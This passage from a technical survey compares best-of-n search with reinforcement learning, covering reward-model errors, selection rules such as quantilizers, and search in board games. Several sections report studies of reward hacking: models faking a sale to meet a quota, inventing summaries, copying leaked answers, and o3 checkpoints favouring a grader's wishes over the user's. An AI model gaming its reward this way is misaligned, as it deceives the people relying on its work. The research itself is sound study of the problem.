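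*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) measured this exchange rate for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model. The reward used in training relies on an object detector to check whether the right objects, colours and positions appear. The test used 398 new prompts, and an image counted as correct only if two automatic judges both accepted it.

| Method | Correct images |
|---|---|
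| Original model, one image | 41.2% |
| Original model, best of 16 | 58.8% |
| Trained model, one image | 68.0% |
| Trained model, best of 16 | 77.8% |

In both best-of-16 rows, a vision-language model, which reads images and text, chose which image to keep. With this picker, even 32 images from the original model did not match one image from the trained model. A perfect picker, which finds a correct image whenever there is one, needed only 7.5, so most of the difference comes from the vision-language model's mistakes.

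Search added fewer percentage points after training than before it, but it removed about 30% of the remaining failures in both cases. Combining training and search worked better here than in *WebGPT*. The picker was a different kind of model from the training reward, so the experiment does not show what happens when training and search use the same score.

The exchange rate varies widely between prompts. When people looked through the images themselves, three images from the original model matched one from the trained model on prompts that did not specify a position. On prompts such as "one object left of another", people found a correct image among eight from the original model only 52% of the time, while a single image from the trained model was correct 92% of the time. With up to 128 attempts per prompt, the trained model solved 20 prompts that the original model did not, and the original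 model solved 3 that the trained model did not. With a further 896 attempts on those 20 prompts, the original model solved half of them.

These results also test how well the tilted distribution describes real training. If a correct image gets a reward of 1 and any other gets 0, a tilt multiplies the odds of a correct image by the same factor for every prompt. Bhatnagar found an average factor of about six, but it varied between prompts much more than chance would explain and was larger where the original model was weak. A formula with one β therefore only roughly describes how training and search combine.

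Search can require far more samples to match the effect of further training. In *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to write code for drawings, using a separate network to reward similarity between the caption and the finished drawing. They estimate that an early version of the model, after 30 training steps, would need between a million and a hundred million samples to match later versions.

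The estimate comes from fitting straight lines to the shrinking gap between the versions and extending them until the gap reaches zero; nobody drew that many samples. The early version had already had some training, and the training reward itself was used to choose the best drawing, so the result doesn't measure errors in that reward. Small errors in the fit can greatly change the estimated number of samples. If scores were normally distributed, going from a million samples to a hundred million would raise the best score only from 4.9 to 5.7 standard deviations above the mean.

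The gap shrank, so the later versions' scores must have been less spread out at the top, either because their drawings were less varied or because the similarity score was approaching its maximum. If training had only shifted a normal distribution of scores upwards, the gap would have stayed the same for any number of samples.

Computing time gives developers a more practical way to compare search with training. In the image study, best-of-16 used 16.4 times as much computing time per prompt as generating a single image. At that rate, training for 1,000 hours on one graphics processor and then generating single images uses less total computing time than best-of-16 after about 134,000 prompts.

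### Training a policy for the search that will follow

Ordinary training optimizes the quality of a single sample, which can make a large set of samples worse. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model with the share of tests passed as its reward. On a set of programming-contest problems, the success rate of a single attempt rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but the share of problems with at least one success in 128 attempts fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. Training had concentrated probability on the model's usual solutions and made some rare correct ones almost impossible to sample.

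Search-aware training changes the objective to the expected highest reward among k samples. In Bagirov and colleagues' version, the program draws n answers to a problem, with n at least k, and considers every set of k answers. Each answer's credit is the sum of the best rewards in the sets that contain it, divided by the total number of sets.

Suppose the program draws four answers, which form six pairs, and trains for best-of-two. The table shows each answer's credit minus the average, so training makes answers with positive numbers more likely and those with negative numbers less likely.

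| Reward of the answer | Credit in ordinary training | Credit in training for best-of-two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.425 | −0.067 |
| 0.2 | −0.225 | −0.067 |
| 0.5 | +0.075 | −0.017 |
| 1 | +0.575 | +0.150 |

Ordinary training reinforces the third answer because its reward is above average. Training for best-of-two does not, because a policy that will have two attempts gains more from occasional excellent answers than from reliably decent ones. The two worst answers get equal credit, so training does not penalize the policy for taking the bigger risk.

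Most training programs reuse answers from slightly older versions of the policy, and the exact calculation then takes too much compute. Bagirov and colleagues therefore derive an approximation that works when the policy changes little between updates. Their method improved the expected best reward by up to 3.7 percentage points over earlier methods.

The objective assumes that the search will choose by the same reward. This is reasonable for code when the same tests are available at the time of use, but risky when the reward has a flaw. Suppose the shop trains for best-of-16 and false refund promises get the top score. Once a quarter of the drafts contain the promise, 99% of sets of sixteen include at least one, so raising the share further would barely improve the training score. Testing single drafts would find false promises in 25% of them, but customers would receive one in 99% of replies.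 Developers who train for search need to test the policy with that search switched on.

### When a separate scorer helps

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-n search but can be worse than a less accurate one for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-n, also depends on how far apart the scores are. A reward model that ranks every answer correctly but gives them nearly equal scores provides very little training signal.

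A separate scorer can also catch mistakes that training has made common. Suppose training on the shop's flawed reward model has raised the share of drafts with false promises to 30%. Best-of-16 with the same reward model then selects a draft with a false promise 99.7% of the time. With a second scorer that ranks all such drafts last, it would almost never select one.

Now suppose the second scorer detects nine in ten of the false promises but gives the rest its top score. These make up 3% of drafts.

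| Drafts | False promises sent, same scorer | False promises sent, second scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 76% | 12% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 39% |

With four drafts, the second scorer removes more than half of the false promises. With twelve or more, the customers would be better off without search, because search finds the errors that the two scorers share.

There is less reason to switch scorers when their errors are ordinary noise. Suppose that true reward and both scorers' errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and that the errors are independent. Tilting the policy towards the first score changes the averages but not the spread or the correlations, so best-of-16 then raises true reward by 1.25 with either scorer. Choosing by the average of the two scores raises it by 1.44, because some of the errors cancel. This advantage disappears if both scorers make identical errors.

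The image study contains direct evidence of shared errors. One automatic judge was a vision-language model, like the picker, but from a different family. It accepted 34.7% of the wrong images that the picker had chosen, compared with 18.8% of the trained model's wrong images. Two more judges of the same kind, one four times as large, made the same mistake. A scorer from another developer can therefore still share the picker's errors. The other automatic judge resembled the training reward and erred the opposite way, rejecting more of the original model's correct images than of the trained model's. In the first human check, best-of-16 on the original model scored 5.5 points below a single image from the trained model. On the same images, the gap was 10.8 points under the judge that resembled the reward and zero under the one that resembled the picker.

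In *Your Reward Function for RL is Your Best PRM for Search*, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue for using the same reward to train a policy and to guide search. They are concerned that a fixed process reward model becomes unreliable as training changes the policy. They train a network to distinguish the steps of known correct solutions from the policy's own steps, update it throughout training, then use it to guide search. This network outperformed three existing process reward models across several policies and search methods.

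This does not show that sharing a score is an advantage, because the competing reward models were fixed while the shared one had learned from recent outputs of a policy in training. That updating may explain the gain, and a developer could update a separate scorer too. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) supports this explanation, since repeatedly retraining the reward model reduced overoptimization in its simulations. The improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization always remained.

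A trained policy might also learn to satisfy whatever scorer it expects. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, graders rewarded a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user, wanted the opposite. The other set reversed these preferences. Later versions followed the grader's supposed preference more often than earlier ones.

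The experiment did not involve search, and the researchers had to teach the models what the grader rewarded. But if a policy has learned to satisfy graders in general and knows what the second scorer rewards, it could produce errors that this scorer also misses. A separate scorer protects best when it has information the policy cannot easily imitate, such as the result of running a program on hidden tests.

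### Reasoning inside a single sample

A model that writes a long chain of reasoning may also consider several options before it answers, but without an outside score or a fixed number of draws. The sampling bounds do not apply because their proofs assume independent draws from the base policy, and each idea in a chain of reasoning depends on the earlier ones. A model asked to multiply two six-digit numbers may almost never guess the product at once but nearly always reach it by working through the steps. One sample with reasoning can therefore make an answer many thousands of times as likely as it would be without reasoning.

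We can treat each level of reasoning effort as a separate policy and compare their answers. The best-of-n limits then apply to search among answers drawn at one level.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, measured how reasoning effort affects exploitation. They built eight tasks in which a model can score well by doing something unintended. In one, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, the program checks only the format of a summary, so a model can invent a summary of a missing article.

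All six models tested at both low and high effort exploited the tasks more often at high effort. For several of them, the reasoning limit was 2,480 tokens at low effort and 16,000 at high effort. The increase was small for some models, and the error bars overlapped for three of the six. Every model also had at least one task on which more reasoning reduced exploitation. In the sales task, more reasoning made Anthropic's Claude models exploit less and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro exploit more. Exploitation did not rise steadily with reasoning, since the two Claude models had their highest or joint-highest overall rates with no reasoning.

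Training had a clearer effect than effort. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of exploitation rose by between 32% and 170% relative to its earlier value. On average, it roughly quadrupled on coding tasks and rose by 43% on the others. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, because the models before this training sometimes did not get far enough in a task to exploit it.

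A small increase in the share of answers that exploit the reward can matter if search follows. Suppose more reasoning raises that share from 5% to 7%, and the search score ranks those answers first. Best-of-16 would then return one 69% of the time instead of 56%.

The models in these tests date from 2025, and it is unclear whether more capable models exploit more. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes two studies in which more capable models generally did exploit more, though each study found one company's models to be an exception. In a third study it describes, more capable models exploited less.

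*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that exploitation generally increased as tasks grew from two linked steps to seven, especially for models trained mainly by reinforcement learning. Much of the increase came at five steps, when tasks also first included hidden data or a recalculation by the grader. Because the kind of step changed along with the number of steps, the result does not isolate the effect of task length. Task length is also distinct from reasoning length, although results from long tasks are sometimes mistaken for evidence about long reasoning.

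Exploiting a reward does not always require much reasoning. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model learned to use answers hidden in mathematics prompts. When the prompt stated the answer directly, the model reached nearly the maximum reward within a few training steps. When it had to work out the answer from a short calculation, it learned more slowly but reached a similar reward. A much larger model that read the reasoning could detect the exploit when it involved a calculation but missed the direct copying.

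## Games and control: when search corrects the policy and when it misleads it

Search works well in board games because a program can check its plans against the rules. The rules determine which positions can follow each move, and the final result is the true reward if the designers only want the program to win. Suppose a chess network gives a move a 90% chance of winning, but the opponent can reply with checkmate. A search two moves deep finds that reply and replaces the estimate with its actual result, a loss. The main remaining uncertainty is how the opponent will play.

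### How much search adds in board games

Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon provided an early test of rollout. Tesauro and Galperin (1996), in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, simulated each candidate move thousands of times with random dice, using the base player for both sides. With weaker networks, they played every simulated game to the end. Larger networks were too slow for that, so the researchers stopped those games after 7 or 11 steps and used the network's estimate of the position reached. The table gives the average loss per move, in points, on about 800 test positions.

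| Base player | Alone | With rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.330 | 0.131 |
| Simple network | 0.040 | 0.0124 |
| Small TD-Gammon network | 0.0152 | 0.0032 |
| Full TD-Gammon network | 0.0120 | 0.0018 |

Tesauro and Galperin estimated that the best human players would lose 0.005 to 0.006 points per move. They were suspicious of the last row because the full TD-Gammon network had also produced the rollouts used to grade the test. That row mainly shows that short rollouts agree with long rollouts of the same network. The simple network's result has independent support, because in real games against TD-Gammon the simple network lost 0.52 points per game without rollouts and 0.01 with them.

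Two decades later, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned entirely from games against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reported an Elo rating of 3,055 for its network alone and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. By the standard Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Search added this much even though training had already taught the network, over 29 million games, to imitate the results of its own searches.

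The gain per simulation shrinks as the search grows. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) rated a small AlphaZero-style chess program against versions of the engine Stockfish with fixed search limits.

| Simulations per move | Rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

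For the last two rows, Braun ran several simulations at once, which can make each one less useful and may explain part of the slowdown. The rating still rose at every step, unlike the accuracy of some language-model searches.

### Strong play without search

Chess networks have become strong enough to play well without search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 270 million parameters on 15 billion move evaluations by Stockfish. The network predicts the value of each legal move and plays the one with the highest prediction. In a tournament among programs, it reached a rating of 2,299, compared with 2,711 for the Stockfish setting that produced its training data. The tournament also included two programs that each played both with and without tree search.

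| Program | Policy network alone | Value network, one move ahead | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

In the middle column, the program already does a small search by trying every legal move and evaluating each resulting position. This search accounts for between a fifth and a third of the total gain.

Ratings from different groups of opponents are not comparable. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) point out in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that the same network was rated 2,299 against programs and 2,895 against people in fast online games. The strongest engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela in April 2026, on a third scale.

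*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) describes signs that Leela's network represents future moves internally, even when it plays without search. When a later version of that network fails a chess puzzle, the correct move is its second choice 71% of the time, according to Miłosz and colleagues. In those cases, search only has to promote a move that the network already ranks highly.

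### Search anchored to human play

Strong search programs often don't play like people, which is a drawback in a practice partner. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested whether search could make a policy stronger while keeping its play human-like. Their base policies were networks trained to predict human moves, to which they added a tree search with 50 simulations. They varied the constant c, where a larger c means a larger penalty for leaving the base policy. The table shows the percentage of human moves that each version predicted correctly.

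| Players predicted | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

With a moderate penalty, search made the program play less like the network and slightly more like the people the network imitated. Jacob and colleagues suggest this is because strong players also plan ahead. With a weak penalty, the program played less like a human than the network alone did. With some settings, the program won more than 90% of its games against the network and still predicted human moves better than the network did. Prediction improved by at most about one percentage point, so the more important result is that the program became much stronger without playing less like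 a human.

In Diplomacy without messages, a seven-player game of alliances in which everyone moves at once, the search has a penalty of λ times its KL divergence from the human-trained policy. With λ = 0.1, it predicted human orders as well as that policy did and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of it. With λ = 0.001, it beat search without a penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in prediction accuracy.

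Jacob and colleagues prove that the KL divergence approaches a limit of at most D/λ, where D is an upper bound on the reward. If D = 1, the bound is 10 nats for λ = 0.1 and 1,000 nats for λ = 0.001, which is much too loose to explain how closely the play still resembled human play.

*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) tests the role of planning in chess more directly. A network proposes 16 moves that a person might play, Stockfish evaluates them, and a small second network adjusts their probabilities. For players rated above 3000, this reduced prediction error by 22%, which Carlson attributes to Stockfish's evaluations after comparing results on the same data with and without them. The error fell by less than 1% for players rated 2500 to 2800. However, Carlson ran Stockfish on only the slower games in that range, about 6% of the total, so the small gain does not show that those players plan less.

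### Known weaknesses of Go programs

Exact rules do not protect a program whose network misjudges a whole class of positions. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained only to beat KataGo, a leading Go program. The opponent loses to human amateurs, but it won all 1,000 of its games against KataGo's network playing without search.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games won by the specialised opponent |
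|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

More search clearly reduced the weakness but did not remove it. The last two rows come from 50 games each, so the difference between them is uncertain. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and at that setting KataGo is far stronger than any human player.

In the games KataGo lost, its estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the decisive capture. The search uses the same network to evaluate future positions, so the error reappears throughout the tree until the simulated moves come close enough to the capture. A larger search can reach that point earlier in the game.

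Training on the misjudged positions helped more. The specialised opponent won none of 50 games against a May 2023 KataGo network trained on such positions, even though the network used only 32 simulations per move. But after further training, the opponent won 47% of games against the same network using 4,096 simulations per move. Training on these positions had protected KataGo against the original opponent without removing the underlying weakness.

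Ordinary self-play may leave such errors in place. *Search-contempt* (2025) gives a chess example in which standard search never enters a position that the network evaluates incorrectly, so the position never appears in the training games. The paper modifies the search to find these positions so that training can correct the network's evaluations.

### When a fixed value network misleads search

*Improve Agents without Retraining* (Hallak, Dalal and colleagues, 2021) reports that adding search often made trained Atari players worse. Each player was a network that estimated the value of each action and played the one with the highest estimate. The search used the game emulator to try every sequence of up to four actions. It added the rewards along the way to the network's estimate for the final state, then took the first action of the sequence with the highest total.

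The emulator predicted every state and reward exactly, yet scores fell in most of the games tested, sometimes to the level of random play. Searching just one step ahead gave the worst results. In one Breakout example, where the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play, the network correctly rated left as the best move. The search evaluated the states one step later and chose right, because the network overestimated the value of states that were rare in training.

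The search agreed with the base policy in 18% of states in Breakout and 2% in Frostbite. Choosing at random among the 4 actions in Breakout and the 18 in Frostbite would have agreed more often, 25% and 5.6% of the time. The search was therefore systematically avoiding the action the network had learned to take.

Hallak and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Value estimates have normally distributed noise, with standard deviation σ_o for sequences that begin with the base policy's action and a larger σ_e for all others. Each estimate is unbiased, but the search picks the highest one, which tends to be an overestimate because of the winner's curse.

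Suppose there are 18 actions, the base policy's action is worth 10 and every other action is worth 9. The estimation error has a standard deviation of σ_o = 0.5 for the base action and σ_e = 2 for the others. In a one-step search, the estimate for the base action averages 10, but the highest of the other 17 estimates averages 9 + 1.79 × 2, or about 12.6. The search therefore keeps the base action, which is the better one, less than 1% of the time.

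The correction subtracts the expected difference in bias from every sequence that does not begin with the base policy's action. With A actions and a search depth d of at least 2, this difference is approximately

√(2 ln A) × (σ_e√d − σ_o√(d−1)) − (σ_e − σ_o)/2,

multiplied by the discount factor to the power d. In the one-step example, the exact correction is about 3.6, and the search then keeps the better action about 81% of the time. It still makes mistakes because subtracting a constant removes the bias but not the noise.

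In practice nobody knows σ_o and σ_e, so Hallak and colleagues estimate them from the Bellman error, the difference between the network's estimate for an action and the estimate after looking one step further. In Breakout, this error was on average 1.5 times as large for other actions as for the base policy's action, and in Frostbite it was twice as large.

With the correction, scores rose steadily as the search went deeper. At a depth of four steps, they were often more than double those of the original player, and in BeamRider they were about five times as high. Hallak and colleagues also tuned a multiplier for the correction, which may account for some of the gain. In Asteroids, the uncorrected search did just as well.

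The model does not fully explain why searching one step ahead was worst. Hallak and colleagues cite their bound on the probability of a mistake, but that bound applies to the corrected search and to trees with many branches. Deeper trees also collect more real rewards from the emulator. The model leaves out this effect because it includes the assumption that rewards do not help to distinguish good actions from bad ones.

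The problem also depends on having trained the network without search. Hallak and colleagues needed no correction when they trained new networks with the search running throughout. After two days of training, the version with four-step search outscored an ordinary network of the same type in all five games, for example by 620 to 377 in Breakout. Training with search exposes the network to the states that search will visit, as it does for AlphaGo Zero.

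### Choosing among imagined futures

Robots rarely have an exact simulator of the world to search in, so some use a world model, a network that predicts the result of each action. In *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues audited one such system, Cosmos Policy, on simulated kitchen tasks in October 2026. The system proposes actions, predicts their results and estimates the value of each result.

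Researchers tried eight candidate actions twice each from each of 263 starting states, letting the base policy finish the task each time. Choosing the candidate with the highest estimated value gave a success rate 1.66 percentage points lower than choosing at random, with a 95% interval from −2.49 to −0.71. Much of the loss came from one task, turning on a stove, but the difference stayed negative without it.

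A better value estimate could not have helped much. In 82% of states, all the candidates had the same outcome, so the choice made no difference. The average loss of 1.66 points therefore came from the other 48 states, where it averaged about 9 points if every state counts equally. Even an oracle that chose using the results of real trials gained only 1.40 points over random choice, and the interval for that gain included zero. Liu and colleagues limit their conclusion to this system and these tasks. A base policy that fails more often might leave more room for selection.

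They also found a fault that silently replaced the robot's camera images with a scrambled mosaic. The fault was rare when the base policy acted alone but much more common during search, so it could have made search look worse than it was. The selection results come from data they had checked for this fault.

### New information and repeated estimates

Search helps most when it brings in facts the network did not have, such as a checkmate, a roll of the dice or a point scored. It can do harm when it only applies the same flawed estimate to more positions and acts on the highest result. An exact simulator is not enough if the search stops before anything informative happens, as the one-step Atari search often did.

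*A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* (2026) separates the effect of information from the effect of the amount of search in a card game with hidden cards. One search dealt the unseen cards at random before each simulated game, while the other could see the real cards, which no fair player can do. Across budgets from 10 to 120 simulations per move, the search with random deals won 10% to 26% of games against an expert program, and the search with the real cards won 41% to 85%.

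A known flaw of the fair search is that it plans each simulated deal as if every card were visible. Its plans can therefore rely on choosing a different play for each deal, even though it cannot tell the deals apart in the real game. With 60 simulations, it lost about two thirds of its games to trained players that did not search. More simulations improved its play but did not correct this flaw.

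How a search combines its estimates also matters. Suppose the errors in a network's estimates for the positions after some move have two parts: an independent part with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a shared part with a standard deviation of 0.1. Averaging 100 estimates reduces the independent part to 0.02 but leaves the shared part at 0.1. Taking the highest of the 100 instead adds an upward bias of about 0.5. The tree search in AlphaGo Zero averages its evaluations, so more simulations can cancel independent errors, even before the simulations reach the end of a game, but not an error shared by every position in a branch. The specialised Go opponent exploited this shared kind of error.

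Two-player games have another protection that Atari games lack. On the opponent's turns, the search picks the reply that looks worst for the program, which favours estimates that are too low and partly offsets the overestimation from the program's own turns. In a one-player game, every choice in the tree favours estimates that are too high.

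## Search rules that limit divergence or discount doubtful scores

Hallak and colleagues improved their Atari search without retraining the value network by subtracting a correction from the estimated values of actions the base policy would not take. Researchers have proposed comparable rules for search with language models. Some limit how much search can raise the probability of any answer, and others lower the scores of answers the reward model may have misjudged. Both kinds usually reduce the gain from search when the score is accurate.

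### Quantilizers

In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction q of the base policy's outputs instead of taking the best one. With q = 0.1, the shop would rank replies by proxy reward and draw one from the top tenth, in proportion to their probabilities under the base policy. No reply becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so the average harm from any cause is at most 1/q times the base policy's, even for harms the designers never thought to measure. If the base policy discloses an address in one reply in a thousand, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so in at most one in a hundred.

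Best-of-ten has the same cap of 10, but the quantilizer gives the highest-scoring replies all the extra probability the cap allows, so no other rule with that cap has a higher mean proxy reward. The quantilizer's replies have a mean proxy rank of 0.95, compared with 0.91 for best-of-ten.

A program can approximate a quantilizer by drawing 1,000 drafts and choosing at random among the top 100. If the base policy gives a reply y with probability b(y), the drafts contain 1,000 × b(y) copies of y on average. The program returns each copy with probability at most 1/100, so y becomes at most ten times as likely as under the base policy. Drawing 10,000 drafts and choosing among the top 1,000 gives the same cap. The program can use fewer drafts by drawing until one passes a score threshold that a tenth of base replies pass, which takes ten drafts on average.

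The cap limits good answers too. If one base answer in a thousand is correct, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 returns a correct answer at most 1% of the time, even if its scores are perfect. The guarantee also depends on the base policy. If 20% of base replies make a false promise, a cap of 10 allows every reply to make one. The caps also multiply over a series of decisions, so quantilizing each of 20 decisions separately allows the probability of a given sequence to rise by a factor of up to 10²⁰. To keep a cap of 10 for the whole series, the program must rank whole courses of action.

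### Choosing at random in proportion to the score

Soft best-of-n draws n answers from the base policy and returns answer i with probability proportional to e^(r_i/λ), where r_i is its score and λ is a temperature. When λ is near zero, it behaves like best-of-n. When λ is very high, it picks one of the draws almost uniformly at random, which is nearly the same as sampling once from the base policy.

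As n grows, its output approaches the exponentially tilted policy with strength 1/λ. For scores between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the KL divergence of the tilted policy from soft best-of-n is at most

sinh²(1/(2λ))/n,

where sinh(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2. The rate of 1/n cannot improve in general. The temperature also caps the density ratio. An answer's weight is at most e^(1/λ) times that of any other draw, so no answer can become more than e^(1/λ) times as likely, however large n is. A fixed temperature therefore keeps limiting divergence as computation grows, like the fixed penalty in human-anchored search.

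| Temperature λ | Cap on the density ratio for any n | Draws that guarantee a divergence below 0.1 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 14 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 366 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | about 55,000 |

Strong selection takes a lot of compute under this guarantee. The rule also depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving the temperature. Best-of-n does not have this problem because it uses only the ranking.

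Best-of-Poisson draws a random number from a Poisson distribution, adds 1, and returns the best of that many answers. Its only setting is the distribution's mean, μ. With μ = 9, it generates ten answers on average, and no answer becomes more than ten times as likely as under the base policy. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* shows that when scores are uniformly distributed, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the base policy exceeds that of the tilted policy with the same mean score by at most 0.007 nats. Ordinary best-of-n already comes within about 0.023 nats in that case, so the improvement is small. A more practical advantage is that μ can be any positive number, so developers can adjust the strength of selection more finely than they can with a whole number of answers.

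### Finding the turning point with HedgeTune

None of these rules tells a developer how strongly to select. HedgeTune, from the same paper as Best-of-Poisson, answers this with a sample of outputs that have both a proxy score and a true score. The developer collects the true scores once, for example from a better but slower reward model. The program converts proxy scores to ranks u between 0 and 1 and finds the setting at which mean true reward stops rising. For best-of-n, where t(u) is the true reward at rank u, it solves

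(integral from 0 to 1 of t(u) × (1 + n ln u) × u^(n−1) du) = 0.

The left-hand side is the rate at which mean true reward changes with n. In the refund example, where the top 1% of replies are worthless and every other reply's quality equals its rank, the solution is n ≈ 9.5, between 9 and 10, the two best whole-number values. For soft best-of-n with a fixed number of draws, the corresponding condition is zero covariance between true reward and proxy rank among the selected answers.

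An artificial test used 60,000 responses to one prompt and a proxy that was wrong only for the top 5% of scores. From about 50 draws, soft best-of-n with the best temperature earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-n. Other experiments used small reward models trained on a larger model's preferences, in some cases with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. When best-of-n overoptimized these proxies, tuning n, μ or the temperature avoided the decline in true reward. When a proxy was always at odds with the true reward, it was best to use the base policy without search.

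HedgeTune needs true scores from the region where the proxy fails. If the shop labels 100 replies chosen at random, there is a 37% chance that none belongs to the worthless top 1%. In that case, HedgeTune would find no turning point and recommend as much search as possible. Labelling extra high-scoring replies makes this less likely. The method also assumes a single turning point, so it could settle on the wrong one if there are several.

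### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues designed InferenceTimePessimism to separate the strength of selection from the number of draws. The rule maximizes mean proxy reward minus β/2 times the chi-squared divergence from the base policy. Chi-squared divergence is a suitable penalty because it limits how much search can increase the average scoring error. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the base probability of an answer with score r by

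max(0, (r − k)/β),

where the cutoff k, which plays the role of a normalizing constant, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw N answers, sort them by score, and find the k for which these multipliers average 1.
2. Calculate M, the multiplier for the highest possible score.
3. Go through N fresh answers, accept each with probability equal to its multiplier divided by M, and return the first one accepted. If the program accepts none, it returns one more draw from the base policy.

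In the refund example, with ranks as scores and β = 0.02, the cutoff is 0.8, and the program never accepts a reply ranked below it. It accepts a reply ranked 0.9 half of the time and a reply at the top of the ranking every time. It needs ten drafts on average to accept one, and it rejects all of the first 50 only 0.5% of the time.

The multiplier grows linearly with the score, while the one in exponential tilting grows exponentially. For scores between 0 and 1 and a penalty weight of 0.1, the linear multiplier never exceeds 11, but the exponential one can reach 22,026. Rejection sampling can therefore take thousands of times as many draws with the exponential multiplier.

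The four selection rules can have the same largest density ratio and still give different results in the refund example:

| Rule | Mean proxy rank, ratio 10 | Mean true quality, ratio 10 | Mean true quality, ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Best-of-n | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Exponential tilt | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

The rule's setting matters more here than which rule is used. The quantilizer performs best when its ratio suits the score's accuracy and worst when the ratio is too large. At a ratio of 100, it samples only from the top 1% of replies by score, all of which are worthless.

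The guarantee for InferenceTimePessimism, like the one for best-of-n, limits regret in terms of the root-mean-square scoring error ε and the coverage number C. Once N is large enough relative to 1/β, regret is at most of the order of

√C × ε + βC + ε²/β.

The sum does not include N, so more draws cannot push performance below this level, though performance that starts above the level can still fall towards it. With C = 16, ε = 0.01 and the best β of 0.0025, the sum is 0.12, ignoring constant factors. The corresponding sum for best-of-n was 0.22 at 200 draws and rises without limit as n grows.

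Developers need to know C and ε to choose the best β, and they rarely know them. If β is ten times too large or too small, the sum rises from 0.12 to 0.44. But even a badly chosen β gives a fixed limit.

Huang and colleagues also tested InferenceTimePessimism with Phi-3-Mini. On GSM8K with the weakest reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while the change with InferenceTimePessimism was +0.9% (±0.9). Most of the other differences were within the margins of error, and with one of the stronger reward models best-of-n did slightly better on all three tasks. The comparison also favoured InferenceTimePessimism because it used the best β for each task, while best-of-n was fixed at 8,192 draws. Huang and colleagues suggest that the gains were small because each answer was either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal in that case.

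### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

A limit on divergence makes search less likely to select any high-scoring answer, whether or not the reward model has misjudged it. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* that this makes the chi-squared method too conservative. Their alternative, caution, adjusts each answer's score.

One method trains a small second network to predict the internal features that the reward model computes for an answer. The training set contains ordinary answers from the base policy, without quality labels. The second network predicts features well for similar answers and badly for unusual ones, so its squared prediction error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. The search subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward and returns the answer with the highest adjusted score. Researchers in reinforcement learning add the same kind of error to the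 reward to encourage exploration.

The table gives percentages of correct answers from Llama-3.2-3B. The first figure in each cell is the highest accuracy at any n, and the second is the accuracy at 512 draws.

| Answers selected by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |
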